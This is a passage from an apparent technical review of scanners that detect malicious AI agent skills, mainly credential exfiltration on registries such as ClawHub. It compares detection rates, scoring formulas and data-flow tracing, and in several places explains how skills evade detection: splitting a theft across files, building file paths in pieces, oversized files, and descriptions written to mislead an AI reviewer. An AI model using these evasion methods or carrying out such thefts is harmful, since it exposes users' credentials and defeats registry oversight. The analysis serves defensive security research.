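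Chen and colleagues tested SkillsMetric on 2,000 skills from a public collection, which they treated as harmless, and 266 malicious ones that they made themselves. For 199 of these they inserted an attack into a real skill, and they wrote the rest for the test. At the threshold of 25, the tool caught 62.4% of the malicious skills with 63.4% precision. Detection varied enormously with the type of attack:

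| Attack type | Skills tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 28 | 92.9% |
| Payload hidden by steganography | 28 | 92.9% |
| Payload hidden by RSA-style encoding | 28 | 89.3% |
| Plain dangerous command | 29 | 82.8% |
| Persistent backdoor | 11 | 63.6% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 44.8% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 41.7% |
| Attack split across modules | 3 | 33.3% |
| Remote script | 29 | 27.6% |
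| Destruction of the user's files | 11 | 0% |

The first row is the most encouraging for detecting credential theft, but real thieves can also use the methods in the later rows. The July campaign that Zenity Labs documented used a downloaded program, so it is closest to the remote-script row. A `storm-report` skill made only of instructions resembles prompt injection. The tool caught mainly those of the 12 prompt injections that contained blocks of code. Some of the percentages are based on very few skills, such as the split-module figure, which is one out of three.

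The weights explain part of the pattern. Each stage can contribute at most its weight times 100, so only a strong taint result can reach the warning threshold of 25 on its own. The second stage can add at most 20 points, the first and fourth 15 each, and the fifth 10, so an attack that shows up in only one of those four stages can never trigger a warning. File destruction goes undetected because deleting a folder looks the same in malware and in a clean-up script, and no stage reacts to it.

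In cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data, precision was 89.4% and recall was 62.2%. A fixed threshold should give about the same precision however the skills are divided, so the increase from 63.4% in the single run suggests that the cross-validated run used a different threshold. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. The published figures imply about 96 false alarms in the single run and about 20 in the cross-validated run, while both runs caught nearly the same number of attacks.

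The researchers also scored 138,133 real skills, at 142 per second. Half scored below 2.6, and 95% scored below 16.8. The tool flagged 2,414, or 1.75%. The researchers reviewed the highest scorers and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as skills for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). These tools need the commands and credential paths that the scoring tool treats as dangerous.

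This scan covered only SKILL.md, because downloading every script would have exceeded GitHub's request limits. That makes it a poor basis for a threshold on complete skills, yet the researchers cite it to justify a threshold of 25. In the labelled test, 400 of the 2,000 harmless skills came with scripts, and about 4.8% of the 2,000, or 96 skills, were false positives. If the 1,600 skills without scripts produced false positives at the 1.75% rate, they would account for 28 of the 96. The other 68 would be skills with scripts, which is 17% of the 400. This rough estimate suggests that the threshold is too low for skills with scripts, which are the most able to do harm.

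### Thresholds and ranking

A threshold trades recall for precision. Lowering it catches more malicious skills and usually adds false alarms, while raising it does the reverse. But raising the threshold improves precision only if malicious skills tend to have higher scores than harmless ones. Add a harmless port scanner, a tool that checks which network services a computer exposes, to the three skills with invented GuardDog scores, and give it an 8.0:

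| Flag at | Flagged skills | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Port scanner, both versions of `storm-report` | 100% | 67% |
| 7 | Port scanner, `storm-report` | 50% | 50% |
| 7.6 | Port scanner | 0% | 0% |

Here a stricter threshold makes both measures worse. When SkillsMetric scanned real skills, legitimate security tools filled the top of its ranking, which suggests the same danger. Chen and colleagues still suggest automatically blocking skills that score 45 or higher. About 0.3% of the real skills, roughly 400, scored that high, and many of them may well be legitimate.

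Counting alerts without weighing them does a poor job of separating malicious skills from harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran general YARA rules on 140 skills. Harmless skills averaged 106 alerts each, while malicious ones averaged 60. A threshold of 11 alerts, chosen on a separate set of skills, caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. A large, useful program contains more text for the rules to match than a small piece of malware does.

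SkillsMetric ranks skills better than that. In its labelled test, a randomly chosen malicious skill had about a 93% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen harmless one. Guo and colleagues also provide some support for giving extra weight to combinations of signals. On average, the npm detectors they tested caught 40.0% of malicious packages with data collection alone, 72.2% of those with exfiltration alone, and 85.4% of those with both. These rates cover only malicious packages, so they don't show how often harmless ones contain the same pair. The researchers also warn that credential theft uses the same functions as legitimate login code.

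A score also lets an operator vary the response according to how suspicious a skill looks. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a 0-to-10 score with hand-set weights, under which a skill scoring from 4 up to 7 goes to an isolated test run. A malicious verdict requires both a high score and evidence from such a run. Chen and colleagues propose sending the roughly 2% of skills that SkillsMetric rates as doubtful to an AI model, which they estimate would cost about a fiftieth as much as having the model review everything. But if the cut-off for review were 25, 100 of their 266 malicious skills would never be sent to the model.

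### Justifying the weights

The numbers in these formulas need their own evidence. GuardDog gives 20% of its score to sophistication, but a crude attack can do as much damage as a sophisticated one, and 80.3% of the malicious npm packages that Guo and colleagues studied used no evasion technique. If a simple theft scores zero for sophistication, the other three factors must average 8.75 for the total to reach 7, and 9.5 for it to reach 7.6.

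Chen and colleagues chose SkillsMetric's weights by hand after looking at how each stage responded to harmless skills and to attacks they had invented. They argue that this keeps the score easy to interpret and avoids fitting it too closely to a small sample. But they tested the tool on the same kind of attacks, so the results could still be too favourable. They suggest learning the weights from real malicious skills once enough are available.

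Truong-Le and colleagues went further in separating design from testing. They developed their detector on 560 skills, fixed its settings and then measured the results on 140 others. Part of their system scores behaviour from a sandbox run with

*S* = min(100, *e*ₖ + 0.1 × (sum of the other *e*ᵢ) + *B*),

where *e*ₖ is the strongest signal, the other *e*ᵢ are weaker ones, and *B* is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent groups of evidence. Unlike an average, this formula doesn't let weak signals dilute a severe one: a signal worth 70 and another worth 40 give 74 before any bonus. However, the researchers did not test how the results change with other values for the 0.1 or the bonus. A held-out test can show that a whole detector works on new skills, but finding out whether a particular weight helps requires changing it and running the test again.

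## SkillFortify and program analysis: what tracing the data adds

Program analysis can look for a data-flow path from a credential read to a call to an untrusted server. If two detectors work from the same lists of reads and calls, the one that traces data can't catch more thefts than the one that only checks whether a skill contains both a read and a call.

### Why tracing can only remove findings

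Every flow from a sensitive read to an untrusted call is also a co-occurrence of the two. So if a tracer and a co-occurrence rule use the same scope, sensitive reads *R(S)* and untrusted calls *C(S)*, the tracer flags only skills that the rule also flags. Requiring a flow therefore can't raise recall or the false positive rate.

Precision can move in either direction. Suppose a co-occurrence rule flags *m* malicious and *h* harmless skills, and a tracer finds a path in a share *p* of the malicious ones and a share *q* of the harmless ones. Requiring a path changes the precision from

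*m* / (*m* + *h*) to *pm* / (*pm* + *qh*),

which is an improvement only if *p* is greater than *q*. With 30 malicious and 300 harmless skills, the rule starts at 9% precision. If *p* is 70% and *q* is 30%, the path requirement leaves 21 malicious and 90 harmless skills, and precision rises to 19%. But many harmless skills resemble `sun-report`, which really does send its API key over the network. If *q* is 90%, 270 harmless skills remain and precision drops to 7%.

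In practice, tracers do find thefts that patterns miss, because the two rarely work from the same lists. Consider a version of `storm-report` that builds the file name in pieces:

```js
const dir = home + "/.aws/";
const secret = readFileSync(dir + "credentials", "utf8");
```

A pattern for `.aws/credentials` doesn't match because that text never appears whole. An analyser that follows the value of `dir` can join the pieces and recognise the credential file, so its *R(S)* includes a read that the pattern misses. A co-occurrence rule that used the analyser's list would also flag the skill, because the extra detection comes from recognising the read, not from connecting it to the call.

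The subset relation also fails if the tracer and the rule differ in scope, as when the tracer follows data between files and the rule checks one file at a time. It can fail in scoring systems too, because a data path from the credential read to the network call may raise a skill's score above a threshold that the two would not reach without it.

### SkillFortify's information-flow rule

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, a tool that examines a skill in three phases without running it:

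1. It infers what the skill can do with eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and environment variables. The levels are none, read, write and admin. A web address implies at least read access to the network, for example, and a POST request implies write access.
2. It searches for dangerous patterns, such as a download passed straight to a shell.
3. If the skill declares its capabilities, the tool reports any that go beyond the declaration.

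Bhardwaj proves that a skill with no reported violation cannot exceed its declared capabilities. The proof covers only operations that the tool extracts, so it excludes a command that the skill assembles at run time. The proof also offers little protection against theft. `storm-report` would pass the third phase if it declared that it reads files and writes to the network, because the model doesn't distinguish a credential file from a table of city names.

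The second phase includes what Bhardwaj calls an information-flow check. It fires when a skill contains both base64 encoding, which rewrites any data as ordinary text characters, and access to an untrusted network destination. Writing *E(S)* for the encoding and *U(S)* for the destination, the condition is

*E(S)* ∧ *U(S)*.

This is another co-occurrence rule. SkillFortify's rules check whether an operation is present, and the tool does not work out the order in which a program's statements run. The check doesn't require a sensitive read. It would miss `storm-report` if the skill posted the credentials unencoded. It could also flag a harmless skill that logs in to an unfamiliar service, because one standard way of sending a username and password uses base64.

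### Experiment E3

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious, with 13 types of attack. Experiment E3 measured how many of the 270 malicious skills the tool would still detect without the information-flow findings:

| Outcome | Malicious skills |
|---|---|
| Detected by patterns alone | 250 |
| Detected only with the information-flow rule | 0 |
| Not detected | 20 |

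The rule fired 44 times, always on a skill that the patterns had already flagged.

Bhardwaj had expected a gain because an attacker can spread a theft over several operations that each look innocent, so that an encoding step and an unfamiliar destination might be the only visible signs. But every skill in the test set with that combination also contained other text that matched a pattern. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether the weakness lies in the rule or in the test set. The paper's introduction still credits the combined analysis with finding attacks that patterns miss.

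There was also little left for data tracing to find. Of the 20 missed skills, 12 relied on a deceptive or colliding name, which no analysis of data could reveal, and three were prompt injections. Four involved exfiltration or credential theft, and one hid an encoded payload. Catching the last five would have raised recall only from 92.6% to 94.4%.

SkillFortify also raises a finding to critical when the rule corroborates a pattern match. This makes sense if harmless skills rarely trigger both. The generated harmless skills are a weak test of this because Bhardwaj built them to contain no malicious behaviour and SkillFortify flagged none of them. The rule does not trace data, so E3 provides no direct evidence about the value of tracing real data-flow paths.

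### Turning instructions into a program

An ordinary tracer can't follow data through SKILL.md, because prose has no variables or function calls. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, get around this by translating the prose into a simple program. Their tool, SCS, works as follows:

1. It divides SKILL.md into separate instructions, using its headings, lists and code blocks.
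2. A language model translates each instruction into calls from a short fixed list, such as `read_file`, `run_script` and `http_post`. Explanations and formatting advice produce no calls.
3. A conventional parser rejects malformed calls and undefined variables, and the model corrects them.
4. SCS builds one graph of dependencies from the translated instructions and another from the skill's Python, JavaScript and shell scripts. It joins the two graphs where instructions and scripts exchange data.
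5. It labels each value by how trustworthy and how sensitive it is and which operations produced it, then carries the labels along the graph.

Suppose `storm-report` tells the agent to read the credential file and pass its contents to a script. The translation would look like this:

```python
v0 = read_file("~/.aws/credentials")
run_script("send.js", v0)
```

Inside `send.js`, the argument becomes the body of a POST request. SCS rates sensitivity from 0 (public) to 4 (secret). When it merges several sources into one value, that value takes the highest rating among them, so mixing the credentials with a weather forecast doesn't lower their rating. A value rated 3 or more that enters an outgoing request triggers the exfiltration rule.

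SCS can thus trace some paths through the agent's context if the instructions spell them out, but it can't predict a transfer that the agent improvises. The ratings are another weak point. Values from environment variables start with a rating of 1, so `sun-report` would pass unless SCS raised the rating because of the variable's name. A skill that steals a token from a variable with an uninformative name could pass for the same reason.

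Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with `pptx_skill`, which edits presentations. Its instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script that uploads each finished file to an unrelated server. SkillFortify classified the skill as harmless. The script contains a file read and a network request, so a Python version of OpenClaw's loose file-read rule would have caught it. SCS also shows how the user's presentation reaches the upload, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

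### How well SCS performed

The researchers assembled 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, checked them by hand and ran SCS with five language models. Average precision was 80.2% and average recall 95.2%. At those rates, SCS would have missed about six malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 28 harmless ones, a false positive rate of roughly 24%.

Translation errors account for some of the uncertainty. The five models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of 400 instructions from real skills correctly by every criterion. If a path depends on five instructions, each with a 93% chance of being translated correctly, the chance that all five are correct is about 70%. This assumes that errors are independent, and some errors would leave the path intact.

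Zhao and colleagues then scanned 66,157 skills from ClawHub. SCS flagged 2,473, and the researchers confirmed 627 of those, about a quarter, as malicious. Two publishers produced 552 of the 627, so the total is weak evidence of how SCS handles a wide variety of attackers.

To help with confirmation, the researchers had an agent use each flagged skill in an isolated environment containing fake credentials. They gave it ordinary tasks designed to reach the suspicious operation, and fixed rules sorted each finding into one of three categories:

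- **Confirmed:** the run produced evidence of the predicted harm, such as a fake credential in an outgoing request.
- **Refuted:** the run reached the suspicious operation under complete monitoring, but the harm didn't occur.
- **Inconclusive:** the agent refused, the run timed out or never reached the operation, or the evidence was insufficient.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how many findings fell into each category. Human reviewers based their final decisions on both the code and the run-time evidence, so 627 is not the number of attacks reproduced in isolation. Some of the other 1,846 flagged skills may also be malicious, if their runs were inconclusive and the reviewers found too little other evidence.

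### MalSkills: linked operations and a model's judgement

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, March 2026) had already combined tracing with a language model. Its example is a troubleshooting skill that splits a theft across three files. SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file supplies a command that copies the user's cloud credentials into the bundle, and a script uploads it.

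The MalSkills tool first extracts security-sensitive operations from all the skill's files, using 2,665 code-matching rules and a language model. It then builds a graph of the files, addresses and values that these operations share. Fixed rules search the graph for malicious patterns, and they require links between the operations rather than just their presence in the same skill. Finally, a language model receives a summary of the relevant part of the graph and judges whether the skill is malicious.

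The researchers tested the tool on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MalSkills | 95% | 92% | 5% |
| Without the fixed graph rules | 95% | 92% | 5% |
| Without the model's final judgement | 63% | 82% | 49% |

On their own, the graph rules flagged almost half of the harmless skills, and removing them changed none of the results. Links between operations were evidently a poor guide to intent, though the rules also cover behaviour other than theft, and some accept a shared file or address as a link even if no secret passes along it. The experiment doesn't show how MalSkills would perform without tracing, because the version without the rules still gave the model the graph with its traced paths.

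Wang and colleagues also used MalSkills to scan 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and they confirmed 400 of these as malicious, including 359 cases of data theft. The false alarms included skills that use credentials to access remote services, as `sun-report` does.

### The same detectors on different skills

Zhao and colleagues retested SkillFortify and MalSkills on their own 234 skills. The MalSkills figures from the retest are averages over five models.

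| Detector | Precision, developers' test | Recall, developers' test | Precision, retest | Recall, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | 100% | 92.6% | 57.2% | 91.5% |
| MalSkills | 95% | 92% | 61.8% | 93.7% |

In the retest, SkillFortify's recall barely changed, but its precision fell sharply. It had flagged none of Bhardwaj's 270 generated harmless skills, while the retest figures imply that it flagged about 80 of 117 real harmless ones. Bhardwaj had warned that real skills, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

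The choice of language model doesn't fully explain MalSkills' drop in precision. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it had 83% precision and 70% recall in Wang and colleagues' test, but 57% and 98% in the retest. SCS had the best balance of precision and recall in the retest, but its developers chose the skills, so its 80.2% precision might also fall on someone else's collection.

### Should a detector require a path?

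The best argument for requiring a data path from the credential to the server is that it excludes skills that read credentials and contact servers for unrelated reasons. Li and colleagues offer a rough comparison from their search for accidental command-injection flaws, which let outside text run as code. Of the skills they attributed mainly to taint queries, 41% had a real flaw, compared with 22% of those they attributed to simpler code patterns. The two methods looked for somewhat different code, and the flaws were not credential thefts, so the difference may not be exactly the same for credential theft.

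A data-flow path also connects operations that are far apart in the code. Li and colleagues found six real leaks in a sample of skills with no sign of a credential near the print statement. In five of the leaks, the program read the secret in a different function or file. The taint query linked that read to the print statement, whereas searching more lines around the print statement would have missed these leaks.

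However, a traced path is evidence of a leak only if the value at its start is correctly labeled as a credential. The researchers confirmed only 22 leaks among 433 skills flagged for printing credentials, although all 433 had a traced path from a supposed credential to the output. Most of the false alarms printed something harmless, such as a host name, a file path or a masked version of the key.

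The argument against requiring a path is that tracers miss some real paths. MalSkills recognises sensitive operations in ten programming languages but can trace values in only four. In a Ruby version of `storm-report`, it could identify the read and the call, but would need its language model to infer the connection. Tracers also miss paths when code hides its function names or builds commands at run time, and when data passes through the agent's context without any mention in the instructions. For transfers through the context, *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) describes a tool that follows marked data while the skill runs.

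None of these studies compares a path requirement with plain co-occurrence on the same reads, calls and scope, so the size of the trade-off in real skills is unknown. A detector can avoid much of this trade-off by using paths to rank findings rather than exclude them. It would show connected pairs first, with each step of the path, and give unconnected pairs a lower severity. This loses no detections as long as someone also reviews the lower-severity pairs. But `sun-report` would rank near the top, and a reviewer would have to check its purpose to clear it.

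## ClawHub's review: an AI model compares a skill with its stated purpose

ClawHub uses an AI model to check a skill against its stated purpose. The model reads the skill and the findings of several scanners, then issues the registry's verdict. OpenClaw calls this system ClawScan.

### The evidence behind a verdict

In May 2026, ClawScan drew on three scanners. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe what each one examines:

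| Scanner | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | Patterns in text and code, such as credential access | What the skill is for |
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines, and the reputation of web addresses | Harmful behaviour that involves no known malware |
| SkillSpector | Instructions, declared capabilities and metadata | Bundled code it isn't shown, and behaviour at run time |

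The model also receives information about the skill's origin and moderation history. It labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts that Koc and colleagues collected.

According to ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* documentation from the same month, if the static rules find a malicious signature, ClawHub immediately hides all of the publisher's skills. Lesser static findings only serve as evidence for moderators. Koc and colleagues give cryptocurrency mining and stealth browsers as examples of malicious signatures, so a match on the rule that pairs `process.env` with a network request is probably no longer enough by itself for `sun-report` to be judged malicious. New uploads stay pending until the model's review is finished.

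By September, OpenClaw had added Tencent's A.I.G scanner, which searches a skill's instructions for known kinds of weakness, and the November documentation no longer lists VirusTotal among the scanners. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that A.I.G, run with the strongest models, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.98 on SkillTrustBench, a test set introduced in the same paper. That score is for A.I.G alone, not for ClawScan's verdicts.

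### SkillSpector's patterns and its model

NVIDIA's SkillSpector works in two stages. The first applies fixed patterns to all of a skill's files, traces some data flows through the code and looks up known flaws in the packages the skill uses. The optional second stage gives the results to a language model, which assesses context and intent, removes false positives and writes explanations. The model can also add a finding if the skill's description doesn't match its code.

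According to its documentation, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* adds 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for high severity, 10 for medium and 5 for low. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill has executable scripts, and recommends "do not install" for scores above 50 out of 100.

Suppose that both weather skills are written in Python and that each pattern matches once. `sun-report` sends an environment variable to the network (critical) and contacts an outside address (medium), so it scores (50 + 10) × 1.3 = 78. `storm-report` reads a credential file (high), sends a file's contents to the network (high) and contacts an outside address (medium), so it also scores 78. `storm-report` would score higher if the data-flow check recognised the file as a secret. SkillSpector's first stage recommends against installing either skill, leaving the second stage to clear `sun-report`.

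Actual scores may not follow NVIDIA's formula. OpenClaw's sample scan of `csv-summarizer`, the demonstration skill that prints every environment variable, lists one high and one medium finding. The formula gives 45.5 for those findings, but the sample shows 31.

The second stage can itself draw conclusions from behaviors that merely appear together. In NVIDIA's sample report, a script loops over the environment variables on line 23 and posts data to a server on line 45. The explanation describes the request, "combined with env harvesting above", as a sign of credential exfiltration, but no finding in the sample traces the variables to the request.

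NVIDIA reports a precision of about 87% with the model stage but doesn't say which skills it tested. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small test which suggests that the first stage leaves many false findings for the model to filter out. The testers ran only the patterns on 107 skills, plugins and configuration sets used or considered at their company, Workloft, and read all 276 high and critical findings. Seven were accurate, and none was malicious. Many of the other 269 came from documentation or test files, and some came from security scripts that contained the credential patterns they were meant to block. The patterns stopped nine of the ten malicious skills that the testers had planted.

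The model makes a scan slower. *SkillSentry* (2026) tested two sets of 200 skills and measured about 2 seconds per skill with the patterns alone. Adding the model raised this to 22 seconds on one set and 40 on the other. The model read between 3,600 and 5,900 tokens (word fragments) per skill. This delay is acceptable for a registry, which scans each version once, but it would annoy a user who is waiting to install something.

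### The coherence check

ClawScan's own model checks whether a skill's behavior matches its stated purpose, which this field calls a coherence check. The model's instructions, which CertiK found in ClawHub's public code, include the lines "You are not a malware classifier. You are an incoherence detector." Under these instructions, a benign verdict doesn't mean that a skill is safe or free of bugs. The model should label a skill suspicious if it has an accidental vulnerability, and malicious if its author is deliberately misleading the user.

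Let *X(S)* be all the sensitive reads and network requests in skill *S*, and let *P* be its stated purpose. In its simplest form, the check raises a concern when

∃ *x* ∈ *X(S)* such that *P* does not explain *x*.

A single action that the skill's stated purpose doesn't explain is enough to raise a concern. For example, `csv-summarizer` raises one even without a network request, because summarising a table doesn't require printing every environment variable. The check also doesn't depend on whether a read and a request are in the same file.

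The weather skills contain the same pair of actions, but the purpose accounts for only one of the pairs:

| | `storm-report` | `sun-report` |
|---|---|---|
| Secret it reads | Cloud credentials, which a forecast doesn't need | The weather service's own key |
| Where it sends the secret | An unknown host | The weather service |
| Does the purpose explain both? | No | Yes |

ClawHub's review could still flag `sun-report` if its author documented it badly. ClawHub expects a skill to declare any API key it needs in SKILL.md. In a real case from April 2026, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) page rated ClawGuard-Shield, a skill meant to defend against prompt injection, as suspicious. The model found that most of the code matched the stated purpose, but the skill used an undeclared environment variable and depended on a rules file from outside the package. An honest author may have forgotten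 to mention them.

An attacker has an advantage in this review because they write the description against which the model checks the skill. If `storm-report` claimed to save each forecast to the user's cloud storage, reading the cloud credentials would make sense, and only the unknown host would look suspicious. The attacker could disguise the host too, as CertiK did in its demonstration by choosing a domain that resembled a legitimate service. Publishers can also send ClawHub a note explaining unusual behaviour, which helps honest developers but also lets dishonest ones give a false explanation.

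The model also has to receive the relevant files. Unit 42 found five malicious skills unblocked on ClawHub between February and May 2026, one of which had evaded both ClawScan and VirusTotal by inflating its file size beyond their limits.

### A hard case: the backup tool

A hypothetical skill called `home-backup` copies folders to online storage, using a storage key it reads to log in. If the user asks it to back up the `.ssh` folder, it uploads SSH keys too. A co-occurrence rule flags this skill, and a data-flow tracer finds a real path from the SSH keys to the network, but the user asked for that upload.

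ClawHub's documentation makes room for such tools. It treats "user-selected file uploads to the stated provider" differently from hidden forwarding of credentials, broad access to private files and connections to unrelated destinations. Small changes to `home-backup` should therefore change the verdict:

| What `home-backup` does | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|
| Uploads the folders the user chose to the storage provider it names | Clean |
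| Uploads the entire home folder, though its description mentions only documents | Suspicious |
| Uploads the chosen folders, but also sends the storage key to a second, undisclosed host | Malicious |
| Uploads the chosen folders, SSH keys included, to its author's own server, as the description says | Unclear |

The model can't catch the backup tool that leaks its storage key by checking each action separately, because a backup tool has to read the key and make network requests. The model can detect the theft only from which secret goes to which host, so it needs to check whether the tool's stated purpose explains each transfer. A traced path would help by showing where the key ends up.

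Even that isn't enough when the skill sends files to its author's own server. An honest startup and a thief could publish identical skills, with descriptions that explain every transfer. The model would need other evidence, such as who runs the server and how long the publisher has been around. A skill can also reduce the risk by encrypting the user's files with a key that never leaves the user's machine, so that the server's operator can't read them.

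ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) page for clawnedhub, a security scanner for OpenClaw, gives a benign verdict with medium confidence. The tool holds an API key and can upload the contents of a user's other skills, but it uploads them only when the user runs an explicit scan command. According to the review, this behavior fits a security scanner, though the documentation has some gaps. Koc and colleagues report that two scanners disagreed more sharply over `granola`, a skill that uses the token from the user's desktop session to copy meeting notes into local files. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, while ClawScan rated it clean because the skill discloses what it does.

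### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues collected the scanner results and final verdicts for the latest versions of 67,453 public skills on May 31, 2026. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of them, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static rules 6.6%. In total, 35,600 skills were flagged by at least one scanner, and 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry.

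To compare two scanners, the researchers divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The highest result for any pair of scanners was 10.4%, for SkillSpector and the static rules. The researchers conclude that the scanners specialise in different risks, so a registry that relied on only one would miss risks outside that scanner's specialty.

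That may be true, but these figures overstate the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static rules only 4,434, so *J* could have been at most 13.5%, even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill the static rules did. It flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of all skills. Of the skills with a single flag, 91% got it from SkillSpector, as expected from a scanner that flags half the registry. The overlap between VirusTotal and the static rules is better evidence of specialisation, because they flag similar numbers of skills and *J* is still only 6.5%.

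The scanners also differ in how their flags line up with ClawScan's verdicts:

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | SkillSpector flagged | VirusTotal flagged | Static rules flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 32.7% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 75.3% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 6.8% | 72.8% | 12.6% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. Koc and colleagues say this is because SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and declared powers, while malware is usually in bundled code, which antivirus engines inspect.

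This explanation is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement that SkillSpector scans every file. Some of the 192 apparent misses may be skills that SkillSpector never finished scanning, because the researchers counted a failed or absent scan as "not flagged". They found no usable SkillSpector result for 1,247 skills, and they say that most of the malicious skills fall outside the results SkillSpector "resolved".

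The 206 skills also include some that don't steal anything. For example, `browse` openly advertises ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawHub blocks it because it helps people abuse other websites, even though it may not harm the person who installs it.

### Credential and exfiltration findings

SkillSpector reported data exfiltration in 2,192 skills, of which ClawScan judged 1,196 clean, 996 suspicious and none malicious. The finding appears in 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones, so a skill with the finding is only slightly more likely to be judged suspicious. Koc and colleagues describe the finding as slightly more common among clean skills, which is true of the counts because there are many more clean skills than suspicious ones. They explain that many useful skills send data openly, such as an email summariser that posts to a channel the user has set up.

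SkillSpector's separate "Data Flow" category distinguishes clean skills from suspicious ones better, flagging 0.8% of the clean skills and 2.5% of the suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues don't define the category, so its findings may not be traced paths from a secret to the network.

The static rules flagged 1,298 skills for accessing credentials in environment variables and 181 for potential exfiltration. These findings appear to come from rules much like the two in OpenClaw's original scanner, and `sun-report` would trigger the more common one. The published counts aren't broken down by verdict, so they don't show how often ClawScan dismissed either finding as ordinary behaviour.

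### Agreement with a partly circular verdict

None of these figures measures accuracy, because two scanners can agree and both be wrong, as they would be if both flagged the harmless `sun-report`. Measuring recall or precision requires an independent judgement of which skills are malicious. ClawScan's verdict isn't independent, because its model's input includes the scanners' findings.

If SkillSpector wrongly reports that a harmless skill steals credentials and ClawScan's model accepts that report, the skill enters the dataset as suspicious and SkillSpector's mistake counts as agreement with the verdict. SkillSpector also uses a language model in its second stage, so the two could make the same mistake independently. The 75.3% figure may therefore reflect good detection, influence on the verdict or shared errors, and the data can't separate them. VirusTotal's 72.8% has a similar problem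 because ClawScan's model also received VirusTotal's results. The overlap figures, such as the 10.4%, avoid this problem because they compare the scanners with each other rather than with the verdict.

Koc and colleagues call the verdicts "silver" labels, acknowledge that shared methods could inflate agreement, and propose having people label the disputed skills. OpenClaw later wrote in the documentation for its ClawScan tool that their study found several scanners with a judge model work better than any single scanner, but the study did not test that.

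### An audit against human judgement

Xiong and Zhang (2026) provided some of the missing human labels in *After the Party*. They selected skills listed on ClawHub in June 2026 whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March, so that the reviewers would see the same version as the scanners. Only 276 skills qualified. At least one of three scanners had flagged 122 of them, and none had flagged the other 154.

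Two reviewers with experience in software security labelled a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They counted a flag as correct if the skill showed a definite concern that deserved human review, for instance about privacy or money. The ability to do something sensitive wasn't enough, and they decided against a flag if the skill's purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate. This criterion is close to ClawHub's coherence standard and much broader than asking whether a skill is malicious.

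Weighted to represent all 276 skills, the results were:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Static rules | 74.8% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 15.5% |

These rates count every skill that deserved review as one to catch, whether or not it was malicious. The AI model found far more of these skills than the other two methods did. The static rules had the highest precision, but the margin of error is too wide to conclude that they are more precise than the model.

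Xiong and Zhang don't name the AI scanner. It flagged about 37% of the listings that all three scanners covered, which is closer to the share ClawScan had judged suspicious or malicious in May (38%) than to the share SkillSpector had flagged (49%). If the scanner is ClawScan, its recall already reflects any information it got from the other scanners.

The audit also allows a rough estimate of how well a registry would do if it flagged every skill that at least one scanner flags. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. The three scanners together missed about 37 of these, an estimated 24.2% of the 154 skills with no flags, and found about 70. That is 65% recall, barely better than the AI model's 61%, while precision falls from the AI model's 67% to about 57%. In this pool, at least, adding the other scanners' flags produced few extra detections relative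 to the extra false alarms.

The audit provides less evidence about credential theft. Xiong and Zhang don't report results for it separately, and they sampled from skills that were still publicly listed in June, after ClawHub had removed those it had already recognised as malicious. VirusTotal may therefore be good at catching known malware despite its low recall in the audit, because many of the skills it helped to remove could not have been sampled.

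## SkillSieve, SkillLite and Cisco's scanner: review by an AI model in several turns

ClawHub's coherence check works only if the model detects both the sensitive read and the network request. In a skill with dozens of files, the two can be thousands of lines apart. A multi-turn review splits the work into several model calls, and later calls use findings from earlier ones. SkillSieve, SkillLite and Cisco's Skill Scanner all do this, but use the extra calls for different purposes.

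### Why one prompt can miss half of a pair

Suppose `storm-report` has 40 files. A script near the beginning reads the user's cloud credentials, and one near the end posts data to the unknown host. If the skill is too long for a single prompt, the reviewing program has to cut it and might leave out either script. Even if everything fits, the model has to find two short passages among ordinary code, connect them and judge their purpose, all in one answer.

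*SkillGate* (2026) provides some evidence of the first problem. Its detector shows a model only excerpts around suspicious patterns, and it misses malicious text in long files that a model reading the full file catches. Reading the full file costs more, and it produced more false alarms.

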